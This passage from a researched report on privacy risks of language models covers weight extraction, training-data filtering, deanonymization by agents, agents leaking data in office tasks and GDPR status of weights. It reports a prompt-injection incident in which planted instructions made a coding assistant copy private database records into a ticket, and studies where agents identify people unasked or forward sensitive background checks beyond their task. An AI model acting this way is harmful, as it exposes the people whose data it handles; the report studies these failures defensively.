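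However, these companies changed their plans because a regulator was watching and could stop the product, not because anyone had made them pay for a leak. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) does much of this supervision through voluntary talks before launch, which its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) distinguishes from formal inquiries. The possibility of formal action probably makes the talks more effective. When the DPC went to court in August 2024 to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' posts, X agreed to stop permanently. But a regulator can find out about a training plan much more easily than it can detect a model giving a woman's number to a stranger.

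Legal pressure can also push a developer towards a safeguard that is easy to adopt but harms others. OpenAI's block on Brian Hood's name may have been a reasonable way to avoid a lawsuit, but it also affected other people called Brian Hood. For liability to lead developers to the mix of safeguards with the lowest total cost to everyone, the law would have to make them pay for that kind of harm too.

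### Leaks that nobody can trace

Victims rarely learn which model leaked their data. A stranger who calls Hanne doesn't have to say where they got her number, and several developers may have trained on the same five copies of her post. Membership tests are usually too weak to show whether a particular model was trained on a single post.

Courts could make developers disclose their training data and relevant chat logs, but this helps a plaintiff only if she knows whom to sue. Courts could also divide the cost among all the developers that might be responsible. California's highest court did something similar in 1980 for women whose mothers had taken the drug DES while pregnant. The women couldn't identify the manufacturer, so the court let them claim damages from companies that had sold the drug, in proportion to each company's market share. For language models, a court would first have to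 decide how to measure each developer's share of the risk.

Most legal claims cannot reach thieves or anonymous users. If someone runs a downloaded model at home and posts Hanne's diagnosis anonymously, she may never find out who did it. A law could instead hold developers responsible for anything people extract from the weights they release. Developers would then have a strong reason to clean the data first, but careful ones might stop releasing models while those outside the law's jurisdiction continued. Italy's ban on DeepSeek's service, for example, does not remove the company's open-weight models from anyone's computer.

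Small developers may be unable to pay a large fine. In the invented example, a company with assets of €1 million can lose at most €1 million, so its expected cost is only €60,000. Legislators could require developers to buy insurance before releasing a model. Insurers would then have a reason to ask developers how they deduplicated their data or what privacy unit a guarantee covers, and to charge careless ones more. But insurers have little experience of such leaks to base prices on, and one widely used dataset could cause many claims at once.

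Strict liability would make a developer pay for a leak even if it had taken reasonable care and complied with the law, so a claimant would not need to prove an infringement. It would also encourage developers to look for safeguards beyond the legal minimum. Hanne would still have to show that this developer's model revealed her number, unless the law also shifted that burden.

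## What still protects people when the attacker has the weights

An output filter works only while the developer runs the model, so relying on one means assuming that the model file stays with the developer. Supporters of clean training data think developers should instead assume that somebody else will eventually have the file.

### Three routes to the weights

The simplest route is open release, in which the developer publishes the file for anyone to download.

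Attackers can also get the weights through theft or leaks. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. A theft can do more harm than a planned release, because a developer who didn't expect to publish the model may have relied on filters instead of cleaning the training data.

Paid fine-tuning gives a customer some of the power that comes with having the weights, although the developer keeps the weights and can check the uploaded examples. *The Janus Interface* (2023) and *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning can make a model give out personal data that it had learned and then largely stopped producing. In the 2026 experiments, fine-tuning did not have this effect on a model that had never trained on the data, and the effect was much weaker when names and details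 were paired at random. Hanne's number has no connection to her name, so it would probably be harder to recover than an e-mail address built from her name.

### How close open models are to closed ones

Larger models memorize more, so open release would matter less if only small models had public weights, but large models now have them too. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026.

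Benchmarks may somewhat overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 tests, open models trailed closed ones by four to six months when the questions were public and by eight to ten months when they were private. Even so, a model about as capable as today's best closed chatbots will probably be available to download in 2027.

Few people could run a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro at home. It has 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even at four bits per weight, the file would take 1.5 terabytes, far more than a laptop's memory can hold, so most people would have to rent servers or use a company that hosts the model. Smaller open models run on laptops, but they generally memorize less.

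An attacker who has the weights can run the model without output filters, remove its refusal training by fine-tuning, and reverse most unlearning. A court can still punish the developer but cannot get the weights back. Differential privacy still protects people, within the limits of its privacy unit. The other option is to publish only weights that never contained the data.

### Books recovered from open-weight models

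The most detailed measurements of what can be extracted from open-weight models concern books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books. They looked for 50-token passages that a model would reproduce at least once in 1,000 tries when given the preceding 50 tokens, then calculated how much of each book those passages covered.

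Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 96% of the first *Harry Potter* novel and 49% of *The Alchemist*. Two models of similar size, from DeepSeek and Qwen, had memorized only 4% and 6% of *The Alchemist*. The table shows two books under a stricter test, which counts only passages that a model would reproduce at least once in 100 tries. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta.

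| Model | *Harry Potter* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Researchers got Llama 3.1 70B to generate a nearly exact copy of a whole *Harry Potter* book from only its first few words.

An average extraction rate can be misleading. On passages drawn at random from the collection of nearly 200,000 books, Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of about 0.6%, yet it had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Testing with short prompts can also understate what the weights contain. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from the same model with 50-token prompts, but nearly 80% was extractable with 800-token prompts.

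Differences between models suggest that developers have some control over how much a model memorizes. Newer Llama models usually memorized more than older ones of about the same size, and Cooper and colleagues point to training choices, such as whether a developer removes duplicates. Leaving out a source is less reliable. Microsoft's Phi 4 had not trained on whole copyrighted books, but it could still reproduce famous quotations from one of them, presumably because it had trained on other pages that quote the same lines. Similarly, leaving out Hanne's forum would not exclude the copies of her post on the four other sites.

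Results from open-weight models do not carry over directly to products with safeguards, which is why Ahmed and colleagues tested those separately.

### Relearning after filtering

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering the training data still protects against an attacker who can retrain the model. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights after removing documents related to dangerous biology from the training text. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a trained classifier to restore some harmless documents. Neither filter noticeably reduced the models' abilities in other subjects.

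The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted relearning it through 10,000 training steps, or about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text also quickly undid safeguards added after training, but it did not restore the missing biology knowledge to the filtered models.

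O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. They think finding good text to train on may be the bigger obstacle. Filtering also did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

### Whether the result applies to personal data

All of this evidence concerns biological hazards, so it does not test whether filtering protects individuals. In one way, personal facts should be easier to keep out of a model. A model can infer some of the missing biology from related subjects, and an attacker can retrain it on textbooks. But no one can infer Hanne's phone number from other people's numbers, and anyone who could retrain the model on her post would already have the number.

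O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works well for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and less well for general tendencies such as toxic language. A phone number that appears in five posts is a clear example of the first kind.

But personal facts are much harder to find in training data than dangerous biology. Dangerous biology has its own vocabulary, so a keyword list can catch most of it, and a filter that is too broad mainly removes some harmless biology as well. Personal facts are scattered across forums, news reports, court records and CVs, and a filter that dropped every page with a name and a phone number would remove a large part of the web.

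If a filter misses the details of 2% of the people in the training data, those people get no protection from it at all, whereas a model trained on the 2% of dangerous biology documents that a filter missed learns the subject only patchily. Average scores of the kind that O'Brien and colleagues measured would not reveal that some people were left unprotected.

The resistance to relearning should therefore apply to any phone number that a filter removes, but the experiment gives no reason to expect a filter to find most phone numbers.

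### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Another approach accepts that filters miss things. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Anthropic and its fellows programme, with others, describe selective gradient masking, which sets aside a small part of the network for unwanted knowledge and deletes that part after training. To remove biology, for example, it works like this:

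1. Reserve a few weights in each block of the network.
2. When a text is labelled as biology, let it change only the reserved weights.
3. When a text is confidently labelled as something else, switch the reserved weights off, so that the model learns to manage without them.
4. Let all other texts change any of the weights.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

The advantage comes in the fourth step, because once the reserved weights have started to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology texts mostly change those weights too. One test used a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) left unlabelled. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on just under 1 million tokens of Spanish. Detectors miss a lot of personal data, so this tolerance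 for missing labels would be valuable if it also held for personal data.

They also trained a model on Wikipedia, removed its knowledge of biology, and measured how much fine-tuning it took for the model to predict biology articles as well as an unfiltered model did. RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, scrambles a model's internal calculations.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
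|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Masking was as robust as the strictest filter and preserved more of the model's knowledge of medicine and chemistry. Masking needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same general ability. However, the model had only 254 million weights, and Shilov and colleagues judged it by how well it predicted text, which may not show whether it can still supply a particular fact.

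In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to already trained models. They used mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. They added new experts, moved hazardous knowledge into them, and then deleted those experts. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, one model's score on questions about hazardous biology rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. With the best competing method, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

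Both methods confine a whole subject, whereas *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) confines what a model memorizes from individual texts, which is closer to the problem of personal data. Each text gets its own small set of neurons, which are active only when the model trains on that text. Details of the text learned elsewhere in the network tend to fade as the model trains on other texts, but those in the text's own neurons are protected, so the memorized wording builds up there. The rest of the network can still learn grammar and general knowledge from every text.

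In models with up to 1.7 billion weights, deleting these neurons closed more than half of the gap between how well the model predicted repeated texts and how well it predicted unseen ones. The models' general performance matched that of normally trained models. The method would suit Hanne's post, since the model could keep what she wrote about side effects and lose her number. But the rest of the gap remains in the published weights. The developer would also have to recognise the five copies as the same text, and Ghosal and colleagues found that the method tolerated an error rate of only up to about 10% in identifying texts.

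Confinement also lets a developer keep the full model for trusted users, such as medical researchers, which Shilov and colleagues see as a benefit. But those users don't need private phone numbers, and the developer would have to protect the full model, because an attacker who compares versions needs that second copy of the weights. For personal data, it would be safer to destroy the removed part.

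### The case for planning around ordinary users

Supporters of filters can reply that this effort is aimed at the wrong person. Somebody who looks up Hanne is much more likely to be a colleague, a neighbour or a former partner using a chatbot than a thief running stolen weights.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people a year ask a chatbot for the phone number of someone they know, and that 1% of them would get it without a filter. A filter that stops 95% of those replies prevents 950 disclosures. If 50 people with downloaded weights each search for one person and a fifth of them succeed, that adds ten disclosures. A developer who neglected the filter to prevent those ten would cause more disclosures overall.

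Someone with the weights also has easier ways to get data that is still online than extracting it from the model. Cooper and colleagues think people are unlikely to use models to pirate books, and anyone who wants a million phone numbers can download Common Crawl for free and search it.

The argument is much weaker for text that was never public. A patient's sister might paste a hospital letter into a chat. If the developer trains on that chat and its filter misses a name in the letter, the model may be the only place where a stranger could find that name. Planning for an attacker who has the weights therefore matters most for chats, licensed text and private records.

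Open release can also let a curious acquaintance get the same unfiltered answers as a weight holder. Any company can build a chatbot on a downloaded model and leave out the filter. Hanne's neighbour could then get an unfiltered answer by asking an ordinary question, without any technical knowledge.

Removing duplicates and masking phone numbers in the training data protects people whether or not the attacker has the weights, so defending against one kind of attacker takes less money away from defending against the other than it may seem. The choice is harder for differential privacy, which currently leaves a model several years behind those trained without it. A developer who will never publish the weights, and is confident that it can prevent their theft, could reasonably decide against using it for web text.

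### What real incidents could show

Nearly all the published evidence about extraction comes from researchers, who show what an attacker could do but not how often anyone does it. To settle the dispute, investigators would have to record, for each confirmed case of harm, what access the attacker had to the model, whether the same data was easy to find elsewhere, and whether the attacker targeted one person or collected details in bulk.

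Developers could provide part of this evidence by counting in their logs how often users ask for private people's details and how often they get them. Nobody keeps such a count for downloaded models, so a lack of reported cases is weak evidence that few occur.

Planted data could help detect extraction. Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer could add invented people with working but unguessable e-mail addresses to the unpublished part of its training data. A message to one of those addresses would be strong evidence that someone had extracted it from the model, as long as the dataset itself had not leaked. This would detect only bulk collection, because someone targeting a real person would not look up an invented one. Evidence about targeted searches by stalkers and former partners would have to come from police files, court cases and victims' organisations.

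If those records showed that nearly all the harm came through ordinary chatbots, and the planted addresses received no messages for years, developers would be right to put filters first. If messages did arrive, or if people repeatedly used downloaded models to find data available nowhere else, that would support spending more on controlling what goes into the weights.

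## Whether clean training data protects a person the model can look up or infer things about

Even if a developer removed Hanne's name, phone number and diagnosis from every training text, a user could still paste her posts into a chat and ask what illness the writer has, or tell the model to search the web for her. People who doubt the value of clean training data think she is more likely to be harmed in these ways than through the training data.

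### The case against concentrating on memorization

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, argue that researchers have neglected the most pressing privacy problems. They collected 1,322 AI privacy papers published at leading conferences from 2016 to 2025 and had a language model sort them by the kind of incident they addressed. Leaks of training data accounted for 48.4% of the papers. Another 43.6% concerned the exposure of chats through the company that holds them, and most of these dealt with remedies such as encryption or training on users' own devices. Only 5.8% dealt with inferring unstated facts, 2.0% with leaks of material a model handles while running, and 0.2% with gathering scattered public facts about one person.

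They call word-for-word repetition of pretraining data an "overrated" threat and give examples of what worries them more. In 2025, if a ChatGPT user gave a reply a thumbs up, OpenAI could train on the whole conversation, even if the user had opted out of training. Security researchers found an open DeepSeek database with more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories. ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment on a web page, the kind of detail people use to recover passwords.

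The survey shows what researchers work on, but not which harms are larger. Mireshghallah and Li rely mostly on individual incidents to compare harms. Less than half of the research they count concerns training data, and the second-largest group is about keeping chats secure.

People who study memorization can accept much of this and still defend their work. The case for dismissing pretraining leaks applies mainly to text that appears fewer than four times in the training data, but Hanne's post appears five times and some people's details are on hundreds of pages. Mireshghallah and Li also grant that fine-tuning carries a real risk, because it repeats a small dataset many times and that dataset often includes users' chats. Memorized data is also harder to remove than a web page, because nobody can recall downloaded weights.

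Memorization contributes even to the harms that Mireshghallah and Li consider neglected. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) invented 822 interviews about work, each using the public details of a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identity. They removed the names and asked models to identify each person. Without web search, three open-weight models named the right person in 15% to 28% of the interviews.

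With search, the best models identified the person in about 48% of interviews. In about half of their successes, two of these models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, searched for the person's name before any search result had mentioned it. When Wen and Li switched off search for those interviews, the two models still identified about 80% of the people. Cleaner training data would probably have prevented some of these identifications, though a model that can search might have found the same people another way.

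### Inference from ordinary text

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) demonstrated early on, in *Beyond Memorization*, that a model can infer facts about someone whose data it has not memorized. In one example, a commenter complained about being stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the commenter lived in Melbourne, where that manoeuvre is common.

Researchers read the comments on 520 Reddit profiles and recorded up to eight attributes per person, such as age, income and location. They then tested nine models on the same profiles. GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' answer for 85.5% of the attributes, and one of its first three guesses matched for 95.2%. It took about a 240th of the time and cost about a hundredth as much as the human readers. These figures measure agreement with careful readers, who may have been wrong about some people, and the comments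 came from forums where users tend to reveal such details. But the researchers found almost no sign that the models had memorized the comments.

They then ran a commercial anonymizer over the comments, which removed every place name it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55%. Across all the attributes they could test this way, accuracy fell from 85% to 44% for facts that the comments had stated outright. For facts that took some reasoning to infer, it fell only from 78% to 64%, because the clues were in ordinary words that the software wasn't designed to remove.

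### Linking anonymous accounts to real people

Inference does more harm when it leads to a name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user's posts to an agent, a language model that can act through software, in this case by searching the web.

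The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and it mostly gave no answer for the rest. It identified 67% of the people (its recall), and 90% of its answers were right (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

A second set of experiments matched accounts in bulk. Language models summarised what each account revealed about its owner, picked out the most similar accounts, compared them closely and gave each match a confidence score. The table shows the recall when the attacker accepts only matches with scores high enough that 99% are correct. The older method adapts a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix film ratings.

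| Task | Candidate accounts | Recall with language models | Recall with the older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts in different film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | about 33% | almost 0% |

People who have posted more are much easier to identify. In the film forums, at 90% precision, the method identified 3.1% of users who had discussed only one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more.

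Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high for people who are trying to hide, since someone who links to their own LinkedIn page is not. They expect precision to hold up better. That depends on how many of the people an attacker searches for have an account among the candidates at all:

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

Here π is the share of people who have such an account, T is the chance of finding it, and F is the chance of picking a wrong account for one of them. N is the chance of picking any account for somebody who has none. If T is 45% and F and N are both 0.5%, precision is 99% when everybody has an account but only 47% when one person in 100 does.

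An attacker can reduce false matches by accepting only the most confident ones. Lermen and colleagues estimate that one version of their method would still find 9% of the accounts at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had an account to find. For that to be true, the method would have to wrongly match no more than about one in a million people without an account. They tested only 5,000 such people, far too few to establish a rate that low.

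Identification rates are lower for people who really were anonymous. Anthropic has published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI, with identifying details removed. Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on 33 scientists who had discussed their past research in these interviews, and believe it identified nine correctly and two incorrectly. Wen and Li went through all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. This rate is probably the best available guide to the risk for an ordinary participant, although it leaves out any correct matches they couldn't verify.

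An agent can identify someone without being asked to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents an anonymous record and a set of named ones, and asked for an ordinary analysis without mentioning identity. Claude 4.5 still linked the record to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. The researchers also chose 40 histories with distinctive details from the search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 with numbers in place of names. From these, an agent identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm. Attaching a name to a history links that person to every search in it, including any about illness or debt.

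### Why cleaner training does not prevent this

Curation and differential privacy both limit what one person's text contributes to the weights. But in these experiments, the personal text reached the model through the prompt or a search result. The weights supplied mostly general knowledge, such as where drivers make hook turns, which neither method is meant to remove. Even if the privacy guarantee held perfectly, a model could still infer which city a user lives in.

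Masking the text that the agent will read can help, but ordinary masking doesn't help much. Wen and Li masked 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the person, using Presidio, the tool that many curators use. At least one model could still identify the person in 85.3% of them. Presidio had changed only 0.42% of the characters, because most of the clues were descriptions of a job or project with no name to mask.

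Replacing the revealing details with false ones worked better, lowering the models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2%. Some models detected the resulting contradictions but treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person.

More thorough rewriting can work well. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested this on 53 of Anthropic's interviews whose participants an agent had already identified. After masking with Presidio, agents still identified between 26 and 40 of the participants, depending on the model. The paper's method uses web search to find which details could identify each participant, then rewrites those passages. It reduced the count to between zero and seven, and kept 72% to 76% of the information a researcher would want from the interviews. A forum could offer such a tool to patients before they post, although Hanne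 signed her post on purpose.

The developer can also instruct the model not to identify people. In Wen and Li's test, this lowered average accuracy to 21.6%, the best result of any measure they tried. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name in its searches. In 58% of them, the model still described the person, often by job, employer and field of research, which could be enough for the user to find the name with a search engine.

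### Leaks from documents, memories and messages

Companies now connect models to e-mail, calendars and customer records, and many chatbots store memories of earlier conversations. A model can reveal any of this without having trained on it. In December 2026, Ireland's regulator announced a commitment by technology companies about training on private messages, but it doesn't settle what an agent may do with those messages while it is running.

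An assistant must pass on some information to be useful, so researchers need a way to tell proper disclosures from improper ones. Most use contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may expect to share with a doctor but not with a bank's loan officer.

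The theory describes each flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. Suppose Hanne's sister shows an assistant Hanne's hospital letter and asks what it means. If the assistant later mentions the diagnosis in an e-mail to the sister's employer to explain a day off, the information is the same but the recipient and the terms have changed. Under the theory, Hanne's public post is not free for every use either, because she was writing to other patients.

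In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test 12 agents on 936 office tasks with invented data. In one task, a recruiter asks the agent for an update on a job candidate to send to the hiring manager. The files with the useful notes also contain a sensitive background check. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra included the background check in the update, although the task didn't require it. The table shows some of the results and the software that ran each model.

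| Agent | Tasks completed | Leaked on the first run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 in OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

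These rates are much higher than a normal user should expect. Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to encourage oversharing, for instance by asking for a briefing that needs no other documents, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something. The differences between agents are more informative, because they show that a model can be very good at office work but bad at keeping information private. The surrounding software also matters, since Claude Opus 5's leak rate was 11 percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code.

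The agents leaked obviously sensitive information less often. On average they leaked 17.1% of credit card details, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They also broke health privacy rules less often than general ones. An agent might therefore withhold Hanne's diagnosis but mention that she has booked a hotel next to an epilepsy clinic.

*CI-Work* (2026), an earlier benchmark, tested nine models on workplace tasks and found improper disclosures in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, depending on the model. Models that passed on more of what a task required also tended to leak more information that they should have withheld, which suggests that discretion makes a model less useful. Teaching models privacy norms may not be enough either, since *PrivacyFlow* (2026) cites evidence that they disclose sensitive information even when they can show that they understand they shouldn't.

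### Keeping personal facts in a separate store

If a model will look facts up anyway, a developer could try to keep personal facts out of its weights and put them in a database, where an administrator can delete individual records and decide who may read them.

The most common design is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. Deleting a document from the collection stops the software from retrieving it. But the deletion doesn't change the model's weights, so a model that memorized Hanne's number during training could still produce it.

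*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) changed the training as well. A small language model first marked individual facts in the training text, such as Napoleon's date of birth. The researchers copied each fact into a database and inserted a lookup request into the text just before it. The training program skipped the looked-up values when it adjusted the weights, so the model learned to request Napoleon's date of birth without learning to predict the date. In use, the model writes the request, the database returns the value, and the model continues from there.

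The database held 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia, and the models trained with it had up to 382 million weights. When the largest model wrote short biographies, 31.9% of its claims were correct, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size and 34.0% for Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times larger. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, removing an author's entries from the database made the model forget that author without affecting its output about the others.

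Later studies mostly support the idea. *Co-LMLM* (2026) reports that factual accuracy dropped substantially when lookups were blocked in a newer version, which suggests that much of the knowledge was in the database. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) found that between 0.7% and 13.6% of deleted facts came back, depending on the database. Almost all of these came from similar entries that had not been deleted, rather than from the weights. An administrator who deleted the entry under Hanne's full name could easily miss another one under her forum username.

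The design has not yet been tested on ordinary web text. Wikipedia states facts in a regular way, while a forum post may give a phone number in the middle of a joke. If the software that marks facts misses the number, training treats it like any other text and the model may memorize it. Zhao and colleagues' method therefore depends on detection, as masking does, though it keeps the facts available to people who have a right to them.

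*FlexOlmo* (2025) separates data by owner instead of by fact. Each owner trains a module on their own data without sharing the data, and a developer combines the modules into one model. Anyone running the model can leave a module out without further training. Adding the owners' modules to one trained on public data improved results by an average of 41% in models with up to 37 billion weights.

Hanne's forum could contribute a module and withdraw it later, but that would remove every patient's posts along with hers. Withdrawing the module wouldn't affect the copies on the other four sites if those were in the public data. A module can also memorize text, because it is made of weights, and anyone who has already downloaded it can keep using it.

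### Permission checks outside the model

A data store protects people only as well as it controls access. Mireshghallah and Li describe a 2025 case involving Supabase, a database service. A programming assistant had full access to a company's database, and a malicious user planted instructions in text that the assistant would read. The assistant followed them and copied private records into a support ticket that the user could see, which exposed the entire database. Cleaner training data would not have prevented this. Agents' memories can leak too. According to *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), one group of researchers recovered private information from an agent's memory just by asking the agent questions.

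A model can mistake a stranger's text for its user's instructions, so access to records shouldn't depend on the model. The database can run each query with the permissions of the person the agent is working for. An agent handling one customer's ticket then couldn't read another customer's records, whatever instructions the ticket contained. Deleting a record also has to remove it from search indexes, saved copies and the agent's memories, or the agent may still retrieve it.

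The danger is greatest when an agent can read private data, read text from strangers and send messages. A developer can often remove one of these abilities. For example, an agent that summarises medical records may not need to send e-mail.

Permissions can't prevent every improper disclosure, however. In Guo and colleagues' example, the recruiter and her agent were both allowed to read the background check, and the mistake was forwarding it. Software outside the model could require approval before certain types of record go to a new recipient, but somebody would have to write a rule for each type, and people who have to approve dozens of messages a day soon stop reading them.

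### Hanne's post and an agent with web search

Suppose the developer found all five copies of Hanne's post and masked them before training. Her neighbour then asks a chatbot with web search what it can find out about her. The chatbot finds the post on the forum or one of the other four sites and includes her name, number and diagnosis in its answer. Masking kept these details out of the model's weights, but the chatbot can still read them online.

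This kind of search is already cheap. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compiled detailed profiles, more than 90% accurate, from little more than a person's name and organisation. Each profile took under ten minutes and cost less than $3. A separate store wouldn't protect Hanne from this, because the facts are on other people's websites, where the developer can't delete them.

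The masking becomes valuable if Hanne gets all five pages taken down, because the agent then can't get the information from a search or from the model's weights.

Until the pages are taken down, the developer can filter the agent's answer or remove private people's contact details from search results before the model reads them. Filtering the results is probably safer, because in Wen and Li's experiments, once a search result contained the person's name, the models identified them 91.2% of the time. But anyone running an open-weight model with their own search tool can leave out both filters, and only taking down the pages would keep Hanne's post from that person.

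## What the law asks of each layer

If a language model's weights contain personal data, privacy law applies to the weights themselves. Hanne could ask the developer to erase her phone number from them, and any company would need a legal basis to store a copy. If the weights contain no personal data, the law covers only the training data and the deployed model's outputs, and the developer has much less legal reason to use differential privacy or unlearning.

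### Whether weights contain personal data

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model's weights do not contain personal data. It reasoned that the weights record statistical relationships between tokens, which do not identify anyone, and that extracting personal data tends to take more effort than the law takes into account. It concluded that people can't demand changes to the weights, and that a company can lawfully deploy a model even if somebody else trained it unlawfully. The training and the chatbot's outputs would still have to comply with the GDPR.

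Ireland's regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The Board answered no in December 2024, in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. It said that personal data can remain "absorbed" in the weights, and that information can relate to a person even if only software can read it. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone will extract personal data directly from the weights or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. National authorities have to apply this test case by case.

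The technical evidence supports the Board. Hamburg describes the file format accurately, and so does OpenAI when it says its models store no copies, but researchers have extracted personal data from models.

California has written a similar view into law. Since January 2025, under AB 1008, the state's definition of personal information has covered abstract digital formats, including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". This would do little to protect Hanne's forum post, because California's privacy act excludes information that people have lawfully made public themselves. It would be more useful to a patient whose sister pasted a hospital letter into a chat.

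### What a developer would have to prove

The Board wants the likelihood of extraction to be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average is not enough. That is very hard to show by testing. Suppose a developer attacks its model for the details of 10,000 people chosen at random and recovers nothing. If a share *p* of everyone in the training data were exposed, the chance of this result would be

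(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

This is still 5% when *p* is 3 in 10,000, so the test can't rule out a rate just below that with the usual 95% confidence. If the training data included 100 million people, almost 30,000 of them could be exposed. Testing the people with the most copies of their data would be more informative, but the developer would first have to find them.

The EDPB acknowledges that a model's resistance to known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. It expects authorities to look at the developer's design choices as well, including which sources the developer left out, how it filtered the data and whether it used differential privacy. Measures that limit outputs also count, but the EDPB warns that they may not stop someone with direct access to the model from extracting data, so filters and refusal training can't make a model anonymous by themselves.

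The standard also depends on who can access the model, so it is strictest for open-weight models. An authority may accept less testing for a model that only a company's employees can use than for one available to the public. It should also consider unintended disclosure, which would include theft of the weights.

VaultGemma is probably among the best candidates for anonymity. But its guarantee covers single sequences of text, so its developers would still need to argue that the model also protects the anonymity of people like Hanne, whose details appear in several sequences.

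A model that fails the test can still be lawful, but its developer needs a legal basis. Private companies usually rely on legitimate interest. They have to identify a lawful and specific interest, and show that they need the personal data to pursue it and that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. Safeguards at every layer can help with the last step if they go beyond what the GDPR requires.

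The status of the weights also affects companies that buy or download a model. If personal data remains in the model, the EDPB expects the company deploying it to check whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the developer has made the model anonymous, earlier unlawful training should not affect its later use. Buyers therefore have a reason to ask how a developer cleaned its data, which they would not have under Hamburg's view.

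The test covers only people whose data was used to train the model. If an anonymous model inferred Hanne's epilepsy from details a user typed in, the GDPR would still apply to that use of her data.

The Board may change its approach to anonymity. It invited comments on draft anonymisation guidelines until 30 October 2026, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping*, from Iceland's Data Protection Authority.

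### The same question in copyright

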